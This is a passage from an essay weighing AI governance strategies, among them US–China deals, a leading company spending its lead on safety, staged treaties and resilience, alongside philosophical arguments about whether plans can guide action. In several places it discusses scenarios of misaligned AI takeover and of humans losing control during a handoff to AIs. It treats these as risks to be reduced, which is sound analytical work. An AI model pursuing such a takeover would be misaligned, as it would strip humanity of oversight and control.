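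This is a good defence of detailed planning, but it only partly answers Popper. The Normandy planners expected to change their methods but not their goal. Reformers who expect their goal to change need a reason to make sacrifices for the present one. Barrett would rather they made society better at improving itself, for example through reforms that produce information and that later governments can reverse. One such reform is a law that expires unless legislators renew it, though this helps only with mistakes they can still correct.

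The two objections therefore give a government good reason not to give up much now for a particular arrangement in 2035. They are much weaker against parts of a cooperative plan whose effects the government will see within a year or two, or that would be useful under several different agreements.

### A careful company in the lead

The AI 2040 team also published a detailed race plan. Among the scenario's supplements, under the heading "Speculative Analysis", AI Futures Project includes an alignment roadmap, a rough draft by Greenblatt and Larsen. It gives advice for Plan C, in which there is no deal and the leading company decides how much of its lead to spend on safety. (Greenblatt's separate ladder of plans, from A to E, has a Plan C too.)

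Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead of its nearest competitor, American or foreign, and that its leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce takeover risk, such as slowing down for several months. But by default these leaders lean towards pressing on, and they will accept a large chance of takeover to improve their chances of winning. Their advice would also suit an American government willing to regulate its companies as far as it could without losing to China, but unwilling to sabotage Chinese projects.

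The company's main decision is when to use its lead. Greenblatt and Larsen advise it to keep improving its AIs until they are capable enough to take over AI research and the work of keeping it safe. It should then stop and use most of its remaining lead to make them trustworthy enough for that job. More capable AIs can do more safety research in a month, so a month's delay is more useful late in the race than early. Once the AIs are trustworthy, humans let them manage further development. The company saves some of its lead because the AIs will need time to build safe successors. Stopping this late makes sense only if the danger before that point is small compared with the danger after it.

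More than one company could follow the same strategy. Alexander imagines the leading companies that take misalignment seriously agreeing to pause for as long as their joint lead lasts. If two careful companies are two months ahead of a reckless third, they could pause for two months. He calls this plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if the world can't get a global pause in time.

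Like the deal, Plan C is a recommendation, not a prediction. Greenblatt and Larsen think a misaligned takeover is arguably its most likely outcome. They also expect real companies to act much less reasonably than the plan recommends, and to tend to push capabilities past the point where they ought to stop. They think humans will then lose control to the AIs without anyone deciding to hand it over, because humans will become too slow to follow what is happening.

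Plan C needs the leaders of only one company to behave well for several months, whereas a treaty needs two governments to do so for eleven years. But those leaders would have to give up most of their lead when it was most valuable, and according to the roadmap itself, chief executives will push hard to stay ahead.

Anthropic recently gave a small example of what a leading company will do to slow down. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage of training a model, while other research continued. He also committed the company to experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's modelling of both measures. In that modelling, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities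 by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Keeping up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. By the same modelling, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. This is closer to the slowdown in Plan C, but it would take legislation. The voluntary measures show that a leading company will accept some delay while its competitors carry on, though so far much less than Plan C requires.

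### A playbook instead of a plan

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a less demanding approach in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), which distinguishes a playbook from a plan. People need a plan when they will almost certainly fail by default and have to reach several goals to succeed, as when they start a company. Karnofsky didn't think AI risk was like that. He saw a real chance, though not a good enough one, of avoiding AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He therefore recommended trying several measures that could each improve the odds, and doing more of whatever worked.

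He had four in mind: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a commercially successful but careful AI company, and better information security. Each could help even if the others went badly. Security is the simplest case, because if a rival needs months to steal a model, the developer gains that time even without an agreement between them.

Standards could grow in a similar way, without a treaty. Karnofsky imagined several leading companies adopting a vague, voluntary standard that would be easy to game. Companies that refused would start to look odd, and might have more trouble attracting staff and customers. The standard would create work for auditors and safety-test designers, and governments would later hire them and copy their methods. The United States might eventually take the much larger step of enforcing the rules abroad through sanctions or cyberwarfare.

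A plan is more likely to succeed if its measures don't all have to work. Suppose four measures each have an independent 30 per cent chance of success. A plan that needs all four has less than a 1 per cent chance. If any one of them were enough, the chance would be 76 per cent. Karnofsky didn't claim that one would normally be enough, and the chances are unlikely to be independent. If alignment turned out to be extremely difficult, which he thought possible, a careful company and a set of voluntary standards would both achieve less. Still, work on a playbook could be useful even if some of the other measures failed.

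Karnofsky thought helping an AI company was the riskiest of the four. Until AI systems are dangerous, a company can nearly always argue that it has to move fast and raise money now to have influence later. He knew of no failsafe way to tell whether a company's leaders deserved trust. He also disclosed a conflict of interest, because his wife was co-founder and president of Anthropic and had significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He worried, too, that standards could slow careful companies and let careless ones overtake them.

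Gradual measures also take time to build up. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* raises this objection to Amodei's advice to start with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and add stricter rules once there is more evidence. Amodei himself estimated at the time that powerful AI was only one or two years away. A policy of small steps is therefore not automatically the realistic one, since it too depends on a forecast that there will be time to take enough of them.

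### The case against comprehensive plans

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and worked for the British government in 2018, objects to making a big plan in advance. In July 2026 he published nine objections to *AI 2040*, and its team answered each of them in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier thinks governments should draft strategies that keep many options open. He says a step-by-step plan for AI and the whole economy looks like central planning. He thinks societies do better by trial and error, except on a few risks, such as biosecurity, that call for precaution. He would also like more competing and distributed institutions, which could reduce the need for a single global regime.

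The team replies that its plan leaves more room for trial and error than a race does. In a race, a company would have a few months at most to try alignment strategies before handing over to its AIs. Plan A would allow ten more years, with the evidence open to outside researchers. Krier points out that if developers had paused at GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, we would understand AI much less today. The team agrees, and says this is why it wants development to continue until AI is about as capable as humans can control.

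The team and Krier are partly talking about different experiments. The team wants researchers to be able to correct technical mistakes before an irreversible step, and it has the better argument on that point. Krier is also worried about an experiment in government that might be hard to reverse. One reader commented on the response that compulsory transparency could give policymakers more room to adjust later and still be a very big change at the outset.

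Krier's most serious objection is that the plan would give governments the structures they need for repression, and that its inspections would catch countries that broke the deal but not officials who abused it. The team answers that the American president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or block the release of its models through export controls. They say transparency would let the public and foreign governments see what Washington already can. But another reader pointed out that a president who uses those powers today faces political backlash and might lose in court, and that routine powers would be easier to abuse. One of the team later accepted that the plan involves governments more than the status quo does, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to handle AI badly.

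Krier also calls the plan politically naive and asks why China would agree to it and what would happen to Taiwan. The team again replies that China is losing the race, which gives Beijing a motive to negotiate but does not answer the question about Taiwan.

Much of the dispute depends on what the two sides expect from AI. Like Pethokoukis, Krier doubts the scenario's growth forecast. He thinks the scenario moves too quickly from AIs that can perform tasks to robots that replace almost all labour. He also denies that superintelligence has to be a single entity with drives of its own. The team says it predicts many AIs with different goals, and suspects that Krier doesn't really believe in superintelligence as the team defines it. A reader replied that people accused of this usually agree with their accusers about how capable AI will become, but disagree about what it could do in the world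 with those capabilities.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan develop that disagreement into a research programme. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). The three now say they expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than AI, and that this will limit how quickly AI affects society.

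They sort other views by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether people take these bottlenecks seriously. Many AI executives take the potential seriously but not the bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to overcome any obstacle. Some of the industry's strongest critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Others see the bottlenecks but treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from disruption.

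Kapoor and his co-authors want to take seriously both what AI could do and what could slow it down, and their main example is medicine. Someone who expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon may overlook clinical trials, which take years, while someone who notices the trials may stop there. Kapoor and his co-authors would go on to ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster and more efficient.

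They apply similar reasoning to safety. They expect very capable models to stay widely available, so they don't want to rely on aligning every model or keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. They see alignment as one of many defences, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. This approach requires less of the leading developers than Plan C does. A hospital that can keep treating patients through a cyberattack is safer whichever company wins the race, and whether or not Washington and Beijing reach a deal.

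Resilience also relies on the favourable assumption that society will get the chance to recover. Bottlenecks that slow the spread of a new drug won't necessarily slow an attack, since an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval. Much therefore depends on how soon AI can do AI research without human help. In Kapoor and colleagues' first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, and they should, because the results could overturn their view.

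### What a race plan takes for granted

Race plans don't assume that rivals will cooperate, but they rely on other favourable assumptions. Plan C works only if the right company is ahead, its leaders slow down when the time comes, and its lead is long enough for the remaining work. If a company spends four months of its lead on safety and its AIs make safety research five times faster, it gets the equivalent of 20 months of ordinary research. If alignment needed ten years of ordinary research, the AIs would have to make the work 30 times faster to fit it into those four months.

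Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even with AI's help, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He reads Amodei as believing that the right choices could make the risk very small with little international coordination. This is partly a disagreement about how hard alignment is, and knowing more about Chinese politics wouldn't settle that part.

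One advantage of Plan C over a treaty is that it can partly succeed. A company whose lead turns out to be three months instead of six can still do some of the research, whereas a treaty that only one of the two powers signs may achieve very little. That helps if each month of research reduces the risk, but much less if the AIs remain untrustworthy until the research is nearly complete.

The plan's supporters also have to agree on which company is the careful one. As Alexander says, Plan C goes better if the companies that take alignment seriously are as far ahead as possible. But if the supporters of three rival companies each believe theirs is the careful one and help it pull ahead, they will speed up the race without giving any of the three a longer lead.

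## The case for preparing plans for several levels of cooperation

Nobody knows whether governments will reach a deal to slow down or keep racing, so some strategists want to prepare for several levels of cooperation at once. They would divide the effort according to how likely each level is and how much preparation would help. A strategist who prepares only for a deal will have little to offer if it never comes. But a frightening incident could also make two governments suddenly willing to slow down, and preparing only for a race would leave strategists with nothing ready for that.

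### A ladder of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, who later worked on *AI 2040*, arranged plans in this way in October 2025. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks them by how much political will they need, meaning how much governments and company leaders are prepared to give up for safety. More political will provides more lead time, the period developers can spend on safety before a rival catches up. The ranking has five plans despite the title, and it defines the letters differently from *AI 2040*.

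| Plan | Political will | Lead time | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive investment in safety while AI improves slowly and under control |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | A concentrated effort during the lead |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and possibly "janky" handoff to AIs |
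| D | A small team inside a company, with little support from the rest of it | Less than under C | Getting useful research out of the AIs with limited computing power, and preparing a handoff that is plausibly safe |
| E | Almost none | Least | Mainly trying to increase political will |

The handoff is the point when humans let AIs run further AI development. Greenblatt puts takeover risk at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E.

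Greenblatt was the second most accurate AI forecaster of 2025 out of 413 entries, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. That is a good reason to listen to him about AI progress, but nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeovers. His 7 per cent is well below the 19 to 30 per cent that the *AI 2040* team later gave for its own Plan A. The plans differ, and the team was estimating what would happen if the United States attempted a deal, including attempts that fail partway. Greenblatt's figure seems to be for a world that already has the political will.

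Greenblatt weighs how likely each level of political will is against the risk that remains at that level, and concludes that most effort should go to Plans C and D. Suppose a researcher could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in whichever world she prepares for. Her work would lower the overall risk by 0.05 points if that world has a 5 per cent chance of coming about, and by 0.4 points if it has a 40 per cent chance. She would therefore have to be eight times as effective in the unlikely world to do as much good there. Under Plan A, even perfect work could lower the risk by at most the 7 points he thinks are left. Plan E leaves far more risk, but safety research achieves little in a company that won't use it.

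Plans C and D both take place inside AI companies, so Greenblatt emphasises the companies' staff and leaders. His advice concerns how to prepare for each level of political will. Raising that level is separate work, and Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040* suggest it could be worth more. Greenblatt has contributed to both the scenario's deal with China and its roadmap for a careful company. This is consistent, since someone can think that most researchers should prepare for a race and still want a few people to have a treaty ready.

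The ladder does simplify political will by putting it on a single scale. A government might be willing to spend heavily on securing its AI companies but refuse to admit any Chinese inspectors. It would then support Plan B but not Plan A, and a campaign that made it more worried about AI could push it further towards B. People who want a deal therefore need to consider what kind of concern they raise, as well as how much.

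### How the best strategy depends on the facts

Besides political will, planners don't know how hard alignment is or how soon transformative AI will arrive. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three strategies under different assumptions about these two unknowns. It defines transformative AI as systems that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task.

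Under the first strategy, Cooperative Development, governments regulate AI so that trustworthy developers stay ahead of reckless ones and have time to spread defences against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and tries to build a large enough lead in the race to protect everyone from dangerous AI. Under a Global Moratorium, governments halt or greatly slow development above some level of capability until it is safe to continue.

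The table gives the strategy they favour in each case.

| Difficulty of alignment | AI in under 5 years | AI in 5–20 years | AI in over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: current techniques are enough | Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate: techniques that are still experimental are enough | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger institutions, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
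| Hard: alignment needs fundamentally new approaches, or is impossible | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins the race, because whoever builds the system will lose control of it. If alignment is easy but time is short, the main danger is that powerful systems spread to people who misuse them, and one tightly controlled project can respond faster than a set of regulators. If there are more than twenty years, regulators and researchers have time to learn, and the milder strategy is usually enough. The exception is when AI is only two or three years away, which makes a moratorium attractive even if alignment is easy, because society has had no time to prepare for misuse.

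The comparison assumes that all three strategies are achievable and that the planner has no prior preference among them. Martin and his co-authors think Cooperative Development would be the easiest to achieve and a moratorium the hardest. Each cell also assumes that the difficulty and timing are known, so a planner who simply picked the most likely cell could go badly wrong.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that alignment is easy and a 20 per cent chance that it is hard. Suppose also that Strategic Advantage has a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if alignment is easy and a 90 per cent risk if it is hard, while a moratorium has a 15 per cent risk in both cases. Strategic Advantage is safer in the more likely case, but its overall risk is 26 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the moratorium. The moratorium would no longer have the lower risk if governments were unlikely to adopt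 it or keep to it, so the planner still has to consider political will.

When the facts are uncertain, it also matters how easily a government can change strategy. A government pursuing Cooperative Development can tighten its rules into a moratorium or take over the companies. Strategic Advantage is much harder to leave, because arms races are difficult to calm and rivals will distrust a government that has just tried to dominate them. A government could switch from a moratorium to Cooperative Development, but chips might keep improving during the ban, causing capabilities to jump when it ended. Martin and colleagues therefore suggest Cooperative Development as the default for a planner who is unsure.

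Unfortunately, they also think it is unworkable on very short timelines, when the temptation to race is too strong. *AI 2040* forecasts superintelligence in 2030 if there is no deal, which falls in the left-hand column of the table. The choice there is between a national race and a global halt, and the right one depends almost entirely on how hard alignment is. A government that started racing would find it very hard to switch to a halt.

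One can consider several scenarios without treating them as equally acceptable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four, including a lightly regulated world much like today's and one in which countries use sabotage and deterrence to hold each other back. They find an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every scenario except the one they call "Off Switch and Halt". But for now they ask the US government to build the capability to halt dangerous AI work and to prepare for international agreements. A government could do both before deciding to halt anything.

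### Building up to an agreement in stages

Aaron Scher also worked on MIRI's strict treaty. An appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sketches one possible path, in six stages, that governments could take toward the treaty from a much lower level of trust.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They promise, for instance, not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals or election systems. Both governments begin tracking chips and funding research on verification. In the second stage, each government gives the other a confidential annual report on its most consequential AI systems. The report covers the systems' capabilities, hardware and data centre locations, but not the algorithms or the models themselves.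 Each government also warns the other before very large training runs.

The third stage is the first to involve real sacrifices. The two governments negotiate the limits on training and research, and they test ways to check how chips are used. The treaty takes effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world works on alignment and problems such as misuse and the concentration of power. In the sixth, it builds superintelligence safely.

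Scher and colleagues give two reasons for this approach. Arms control agreements have usually grown out of smaller confidence-building measures, and governments can take the early steps now, although they do not yet have the will for the treaty.

Governments would also phase in enforcement of the treaty itself. Inspectors would monitor every cluster of more than 10,000 H100 chips from the first day and every cluster of more than 1,000 by the tenth. They would reach clusters of about 100 by day 100, and the smallest ones the treaty covers in the second year. These deadlines roughly match how long a cluster of each size would need to reach the treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations: a little over a day for 10,000 H100s, about twelve days for 1,000, and two years for 16. Governments would therefore get much of the treaty's protection before they had found most of the clusters.

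The proposal also estimates how much time different coalitions could gain. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which falls within Greenblatt's range for Plan C. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Only global enforcement could provide the decades that the MIRI researchers think alignment may need.

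Staging is weak because its first two stages do nothing to slow AI down. Historically, better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if governments spent three years building trust, developers could train an equally capable model with a twenty-seventh of the operations, and the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²² to stop them. Chips would also have spread to more places, so the treaty could be ineffective by the time governments agreed to it.

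The early stages look more useful as preparation for skipping straight to the later ones. If an incident frightened national leaders into a sudden halt, as in many of the AI Futures Project's games, they would be much better off with officials who already knew where most of the chips were and had tested a way to monitor them.

### Reforms that leave room to learn

Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, proposes that reformers make society better at improving itself, which supports this kind of preparation. He points out that people can judge a reform's effects far better once it is in place than they can predict them. He calls reforms that make further improvements easier "progressive", without the usual political meaning. A government should sometimes choose a policy with smaller immediate benefits because it will learn more from it or can change course more easily afterwards.

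Barrett thinks a society also needs ways to act on what it learns, by keeping the reforms that work and removing those that fail. He calls these selection mechanisms. In a democracy, for example, officials might monitor a new policy, and voters and legislators would then decide whether to keep it. But he does not want every option to stay open. Once an institution has solved a problem, it should be hard to dismantle for as long as it keeps solving it.

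Suppose the United States and China each opened one data centre to the other for a year, to test whether inspectors could tell training new models from running old ones. Either government could end the trial. If it succeeded, negotiators could use the inspection method in a treaty, and regulators could use it on their own companies. If it failed, people who favour race plans would have better evidence that a deal can't work. By contrast, merging the American AI companies into a secret national project would teach outsiders little and be hard to undo.

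Such trials can also fail. In *Social Experimentation in an Unjust World*, Barrett and Buchanan (2023) observe that experiments might not produce relevant information, and that people might not run the most informative ones or use the results. All three could happen here. Inspecting one declared data centre reveals nothing about undeclared ones. Governments might agree to test only methods that they expect to cause them little trouble. And a company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model might release the model anyway.

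Some mistakes with AI would also be impossible to correct, but Barrett rules out experiments that impose severe risks on people who have not agreed to bear them. This rule would forbid a lot in AI, since a company that trains a system it might lose control of is running such an experiment. His approach supports experimenting with inspections, reporting rules and limits on training, but not building dangerous systems to find out what they do.

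Keeping options open also requires early action. Each year without chip tracking makes a later halt harder to enforce, so a government that wants the option of a halt in 2030 has to start preparing well before then, even if it hopes never to use it.

### What it costs to prepare for several worlds

AI safety is a small field, and if its members prepare for five levels of cooperation, they may finish nothing. Some work is of little use until it is complete. For example, if a reliable inspection method and a safe handoff procedure each needed ten engineers, and the field had only ten, splitting them equally would produce neither.

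*We need breadth first AI safety plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for outlining plans for the main scenarios before working out any one of them in detail. It argues that the first branches of a plan matter most because they account for the most probability. Sketching those branches takes far fewer people than carrying them out, and the sketches can show where the larger effort should go. The *AI 2040* roadmap for a careful company is an example that takes little extra work. It concentrates on one scenario but, as *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains, includes many notes on which decisions should change if events turn out differently.

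Much of the work also serves more than one plan. Good security protects a company's lead under Plan C, and under a treaty it keeps dangerous models away from countries that haven't signed. People's skills differ, and an arms control expert would probably contribute little to alignment research if the field gave up on treaties. The objection is a strong reason not to divide effort equally among the plans, which Greenblatt doesn't propose anyway, but a much weaker reason to have no plan for the less likely worlds.

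Another worry is that a well-known fallback makes people less eager to reach an agreement. A president who believes that a careful company can probably handle the danger has less reason to make painful concessions to Beijing. In the game in the first section, for example, precautions that reduced the harm from racing also removed each country's reason to hold back.

Some fallbacks have the opposite effect, though. In the version of that game where racing is very damaging, a country gets 6 if both sides are careful and only 1 if it is careful while its rival accelerates. Holding back is worthwhile only if the country is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. Suppose it prepares defences that would protect it if the rival cheated, which raises the 1 to a 2 and changes nothing else. It then needs to be only more than half sure, because it would lose less if the rival cheated.

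A fallback plan's effect on an agreement depends on whom it protects. Early detection of cheating and stronger defences against a rival's AI make signing less dangerous. Techniques that make racing safer for everyone may make signing seem less urgent, but they will also save lives if the race happens anyway, and withholding them to keep up the pressure to sign would be reckless. It would be better to publish them with honest estimates of the remaining risk. Few politicians will feel they can stop negotiating if they read that the leading company's plan would quite likely end in a takeover.

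The third and most serious cost is that some preparations for one world do direct damage in another. Scher and colleagues advise governments not to build covert data centres, which would help in a race but would make any later declaration of chips hard to believe. Suppose a secret data centre would lower takeover risk by 1 percentage point in a race, and a race has a 90 per cent chance. Building it would also reduce the chance of a deal from 10 to 7 per cent, and a deal would lower the risk by 40 points. On average, the data centre would lower the risk by about 0.9 points by helping in a race and raise it by 1.2 points by making a deal less likely. The government should therefore not build it, even though a race is nine times as likely as a deal. If the data centre's benefit in a race were large enough, the government should build it.

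Governments can avoid many of these conflicts by doing the compatible work first. They can track chips, set up hotlines and improve security at AI companies without making a deal less likely, and they can plan more hostile measures without carrying them out. But some choices can't be put off. A company has to decide this year, for example, whether to publish its training methods. Publication would let outside researchers check its safety claims, as *AI 2040* recommends, but would also help every rival catch up. Secrecy keeps more options open, since a company can publish later but can't withdraw a method once it's published. Barrett's aims of learning more and staying flexible therefore conflict in this case.

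## Can a plan guide action if others will not follow it?

*AI 2040* describes a deal, but none of its authors who gave odds on it put them above 15 per cent. Many readers will therefore dismiss the plan as unrealistic, which can mean at least three things. It can mean that nobody could carry the plan out, for example because inspectors cannot find small computers that can train dangerous systems. It can mean that governments could carry it out but will refuse. Or it can mean that the plan describes only what everyone should do together, so a reader who agrees with all of it still doesn't know what to do individually.

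The remedy depends on why the plan fails to guide action. If others cannot follow it, engineers can sometimes make it feasible by inventing a better inspection method. If others refuse, they need persuasion or different incentives. A plan that gives its readers nothing to do may only need to be rewritten with separate advice for each of them.

### Inability and unwillingness

Many people accept that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The philosopher David Estlund grants this for the sake of argument in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), but he denies that being unwilling to do something also removes the duty to do it. He counts a person as able to do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. In *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020), he gives the example of dancing like a chicken during a lecture, which he could easily do but never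 will. Similarly, a society may be able to meet a standard of justice even if it never will.

Some people seem unable even to try. Estlund imagines a man called Bill who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to bring himself to take it to the kerb. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, and he would easily manage it if he tried. His selfishness doesn't release him from the duty. Estlund then imagines a line of equally selfish people behind Bill and concludes that, even if it included everyone, none of them would have a better excuse than he does.

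A chief executive who can't bring herself to give up her company's lead is in much the same position as Bill. If her company ought to stop at a dangerous point, it is no defence that she won't stop, or that no other chief executive would either.

Estlund is defending principles of justice, and he says that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. *AI 2040* is an institutional proposal, so it needs the defence AI Futures Project gave when announcing it, that the plan is "plausible enough to aim for". If the United States and China race, Estlund's argument supports the judgement that they should have done otherwise, but it doesn't show that anyone should have spent a year drafting a treaty for them.

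His definition of ability also has an awkward result when there are two parties. The United States could try to make a treaty, never give up, and still fail because China refused. The two countries can make a treaty only together. Washington alone can still offer terms, pay for research on inspections and regulate its own companies. For an adviser in Washington, Beijing's unwillingness therefore limits what her own government can achieve.

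### Other people's refusals

Enoch's *Against Utopianism* (2018) turns this into an objection to Estlund. Enoch agrees that people can't escape a duty by predicting that they will break it. If someone tells you to save a drowning child and you reply that you're not going to, you haven't given a reason why you shouldn't. But politics always involves more than one agent, and one agent's failures can change what another ought to do.

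Enoch describes a professor who ought to accept a request to referee a paper and review it on time, but who will put it off if he accepts. The professor's laziness doesn't excuse him, but if an assistant who knows about it decides which requests to accept, the assistant should decline. Enoch thinks most complaints that a theory is unrealistic are about decisions like the assistant's. People who object that Marxism ignores human selfishness, for instance, can mean that a state would be unwise to build institutions that rely on unselfish citizens. Estlund proves only that the citizens have no excuse, so Enoch thinks he leaves the more important objection unanswered.

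On Enoch's view, planners should specify whose conduct they are asking about. If they ask what the United States and China ought to do, the reluctance of both governments is irrelevant. If they ask what the United States ought to do, China's reluctance becomes relevant, but America's own is still no excuse. For a researcher or a single company, the reluctance of both governments is part of the situation. Agreeing to a treaty could therefore be right for the two governments even if working toward one would be a poor use of the researcher's year. Planners can also rewrite a plan that gives its readers nothing to do now by addressing each reader separately, with a realistic forecast of what the others will do.

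Schmidtz also accepts Estlund's point about a lone weak-willed person, but he distinguishes that case from strategic settings, where several people respond to one another's choices. What would happen if everyone held back is a different question from what others will do if I hold back.

This helps both critics and defenders of cooperative plans. Unlike the weather, a rival may be reacting to the forecaster. Enoch mentions in a footnote that some duties hold only if other people do their part, and that saying "I'm not gonna" might then remove the duty. Suppose each of two governments ought to hold back only if the other does. If one announces that it will race and the other starts racing in response, the first no longer has a duty to hold back, but only because of its own announcement. A planner who treats a rival's non-compliance as a fact should therefore check how far her own side is causing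 it.

Sometimes each party can defend its conduct and the result is still a moral failure. In another of Estlund's examples, a patient will die unless Dr Slice operates and Dr Patch stitches the wound. If Slice operates and nobody stitches, the death will be agonising. Each doctor will go golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, since nobody will close the wound, and Patch has no wound to close. Neither seems to be breaking a duty, yet many people feel that the doctors have wronged the patient. Estlund's solution is a "plural requirement". If either doctor does his part, the other must do his, and it ought to be the case that both do, but no single agent has a duty to bring about both actions.

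Two countries that both accelerate in an assurance game are in a similar position, since neither would gain by holding back alone. But each of Estlund's doctors would go golfing even if the other stayed, whereas each country would hold back if it were confident that the other would. Each country can therefore start now by finding out whether its rival is willing to hold back and showing that it is willing itself. A plan for cooperation can guide those steps before anyone has agreed to it. Whether a willing country must also do more than its fair share is a separate question.

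### Professor Procrastinate

Enoch's professor comes from a long-running debate about whether people should take their own future failures into account. Holly Smith published the original case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made Professor Procrastinate famous in a 1986 paper, *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper she is about to present as a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job. If the professor declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If the professor agrees but doesn't review it, the student will get no job. The professor could do the review, but after agreeing would freely choose not to.

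An AI company can face a choice with the same structure. It could race to the front, then pause when its systems become dangerous and use its lead to make them safe. It could stay out, which would leave the lead to less careful companies but give them one fewer rival. Or it could race to the front and then fail to pause. The takeover risks in the table are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Professor | Company | Takeover risk |
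|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Agrees and reviews the paper | Races and pauses | 10% |
| Middling | Declines | Stays out | 20% |
| Worst | Agrees and doesn't review it | Races and fails to pause | 35% |

Possibilists think an act is obligatory if it belongs to the best series of acts the agent could perform over the rest of her life. They would tell the professor to agree, because the best available option is to agree and then review the paper. They would tell the company to race, and to pause when the time comes. Actualists compare what would actually happen after each choice. They would tell the professor to decline if the review wouldn't get done, and the company to stay out of the race if it wouldn't pause.

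Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, thought that Procrastinate ought to say no, but also that he ought to say yes and then write. These two claims seem to contradict each other. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer, which is that Procrastinate can still do everything he ought to do. The reason for saying no is that he wouldn't write, and that reason would disappear if he said yes and wrote.

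The answer requires accepting that someone can have a duty to do two things together without having a duty to do each of them, and Estlund agrees. It is good to have steak and steak sauce, but the sauce may be no good without the steak. Estlund also points out that the professor's duty to decline exists only because he is going to neglect the work, while his duty to accept and do the work remains whatever he does.

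Jackson and Pargetter also separate evaluating options from deciding which options to compare, and *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) treats these as two different disputes. Which options to compare depends on the question. If the company's board asks whether to enter the race, it should compare entering with staying out and predict what would follow each. If it asks how the company should behave over the next five years, racing and then pausing is one of the options. Both answers can be correct, but a company would mislead people who asked whether it should enter if it answered the five-year question instead.

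Possibilism and actualism both have problems. A company that follows possibilism may race to the front, fail to pause and bring about the worst outcome. A company that follows actualism can use its own expected misconduct as an excuse for racing. Suppose its managers know that if they stayed out of the race, they would sell their computing power to a developer with no safety staff, creating a takeover risk of 40 per cent. Racing without a pause would carry a lower risk, 35 per cent, so actualism would recommend it even though the managers could stay out and decline to sell.

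Real boards don't know whether they would pause. Philosophers in this debate usually write as if there were a fact about what an agent would do. *Probabilism*, a 2023 paper, develops an alternative for a future that is still open. Using the risks in the table, if a company has a probability *q* of pausing, racing carries an average risk of 35 − 25*q* per cent. That is lower than the 20 per cent risk of staying out only if *q* is above 60 per cent. A company with an even chance of pausing should stay out, since racing would carry a risk of 22.5 per cent.

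The company can also change *q*. A person can sometimes make a decision now that will hold for months, but at other times she can predict that her resolve will fade. A company that doubts its resolve could, before entering the race, give an outside body the power to stop its training runs. If that raised the chance of a pause from 50 to 80 per cent, the risk of racing would fall to 15 per cent, and an actualist would tell it to enter. The timing matters because a company in the lead will have more reason to refuse such a check than one that is just starting.

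An engineer considering a job at a company, an investor, or an official deciding whether to license it is in the position of the professor's assistant. Even a possibilist can tell them to treat the company's likely failure to pause as a fact, because the failure wouldn't be their own. The dispute between actualists and possibilists therefore matters much less to them than evidence about whether the company will pause, which an argument that it could pause doesn't provide.

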